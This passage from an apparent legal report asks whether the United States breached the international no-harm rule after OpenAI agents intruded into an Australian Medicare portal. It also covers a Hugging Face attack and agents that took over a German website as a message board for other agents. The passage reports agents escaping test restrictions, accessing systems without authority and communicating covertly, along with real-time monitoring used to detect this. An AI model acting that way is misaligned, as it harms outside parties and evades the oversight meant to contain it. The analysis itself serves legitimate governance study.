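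Kwon's evidence only partly helps Australia. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and gets an alert if one uses the internet unexpectedly. Because of this, the company told New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That suggests a regulator could have required better monitoring, but the alert did not prevent that access. Kwon's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that Australia could have had an earlier warning than for the claim that anyone could have stopped the intrusion.

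If Australia did prove a breach, it could seek a declaration, a promise of better supervision, and the extra costs of its investigation. The United States could reply that Australia had contributed to its own loss by keeping an outdated portal online and failing to detect the intruder. An international court would very likely need American consent to hear the case. Australia would probably lose on the evidence published so far.

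### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of the table changes only one fact of the case. In the last column, an OpenAI employee tells a federal regulator in May that internal agents are getting past restrictions online, and the regulator does nothing.

| Question | Actual case | The agent disables a hospital system | A second intrusion in October | A regulator ignores a warning in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
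| Significant harm? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Did US officials know enough? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Was US care inadequate? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Would proper care have prevented it? | Not proven | Not proven | More plausible | More plausible |
| Breach? | Probably not | Uncertain | Only if risk alone is enough | Only if risk alone is enough |

If the agent had disabled a hospital system and patients had died as a result, the harm would clearly have been significant. But the deaths would not change what American officials knew beforehand. A government must take more care to prevent more serious harm only if it could have foreseen that harm, so the United States might still have a defence.

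A second intrusion would remove most of that defence, because by October officials knew about the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. A government that still relied on voluntary promises after that would struggle to show due diligence. If the access that OpenAI reported to New South Wales took place after August, something close to a second intrusion has already happened.

The ignored warning is the clearest case of carelessness, because officials would have had actual knowledge and a chance to act. They could have required real-time monitoring, for instance, or paused the use of such agents online. If the regulator had instead investigated and ordered reasonable precautions, the warning would have helped the United States' case.

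Neither of the last two changes makes the damage significant, so they would support a claim only if a state can breach the rule by tolerating a serious risk. Even then, Australia could expect little more than a declaration that the rule had been breached. No single change gives Australia a strong claim for compensation, but a disabled hospital combined with prior knowledge would, if Australia could also prove that proper supervision would have prevented the attack.

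### Hugging Face and the German website

The attack on Hugging Face was far larger, but it mainly involved companies based in the United States, so American law can deal with most of it. Another country would have a claim under the no-harm rule only for damage to its own people or systems, such as users whose data the agents took.

The German incident is closer to the Medicare case. In the spring of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board for other agents, according to a Reuters report quoted on EJIL: Talk!. The incident was not disclosed until September. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes the target as Wikipedia in Germany, but the quoted Reuters passage does not.

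Germany would have a stronger legal position than Australia in one respect. It accepts a duty of care in cyberspace, and its view that a loss of function can violate sovereignty fits the takeover of a website better than the copying of files. But a privately run website is not a governmental function, and there is no published estimate of the damage. American officials also had less reason to expect such behaviour in the spring than in June.

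The German incident could also matter to Australia's claim. If the United States had required developers to report such incidents, officials might have heard about the website before the Medicare intrusion, depending on when OpenAI found out.

### What the governments relied on

Australia's published response does not appear to invoke the no-harm rule against the United States. Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee. *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), shows that the government's review focused on Australian law, the duties of AI companies and common international standards for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Albanese also used the incident at the UN to argue for standards that keep AI working for people.

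The November recommendations ask the government to consider mandatory incident reports with deadlines, and a new offence that would apply when a model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This duty resembles due diligence, but Australia would impose it directly on the company instead of asking the American government to supervise the company. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Bot Mutiny.

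British politicians reacted similarly to the Hugging Face attack. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (UK Parliament, 2026), a letter of 4 September, asked the AI minister what the attack meant for Britain's own safety framework. On Germany, the accounts on EJIL: Talk! and MLex concern OpenAI's conduct and mention no German claim against the United States. On 2 October, van Benthem wrote that such incidents had so far involved relations among companies or between companies and governments, but might soon affect relations between states.

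Australia's silence on the no-harm rule is weak evidence about whether the rule applied. The government could have thought that it did and still seen no advantage in saying so, because the United States is an ally, the damage was small, and pressure on OpenAI produced an apology, technical briefings and support for mandatory disclosure. But customary law depends on states asserting their rights, and Australia has not yet done so over this intrusion, the first known by an AI agent into one of its government systems.
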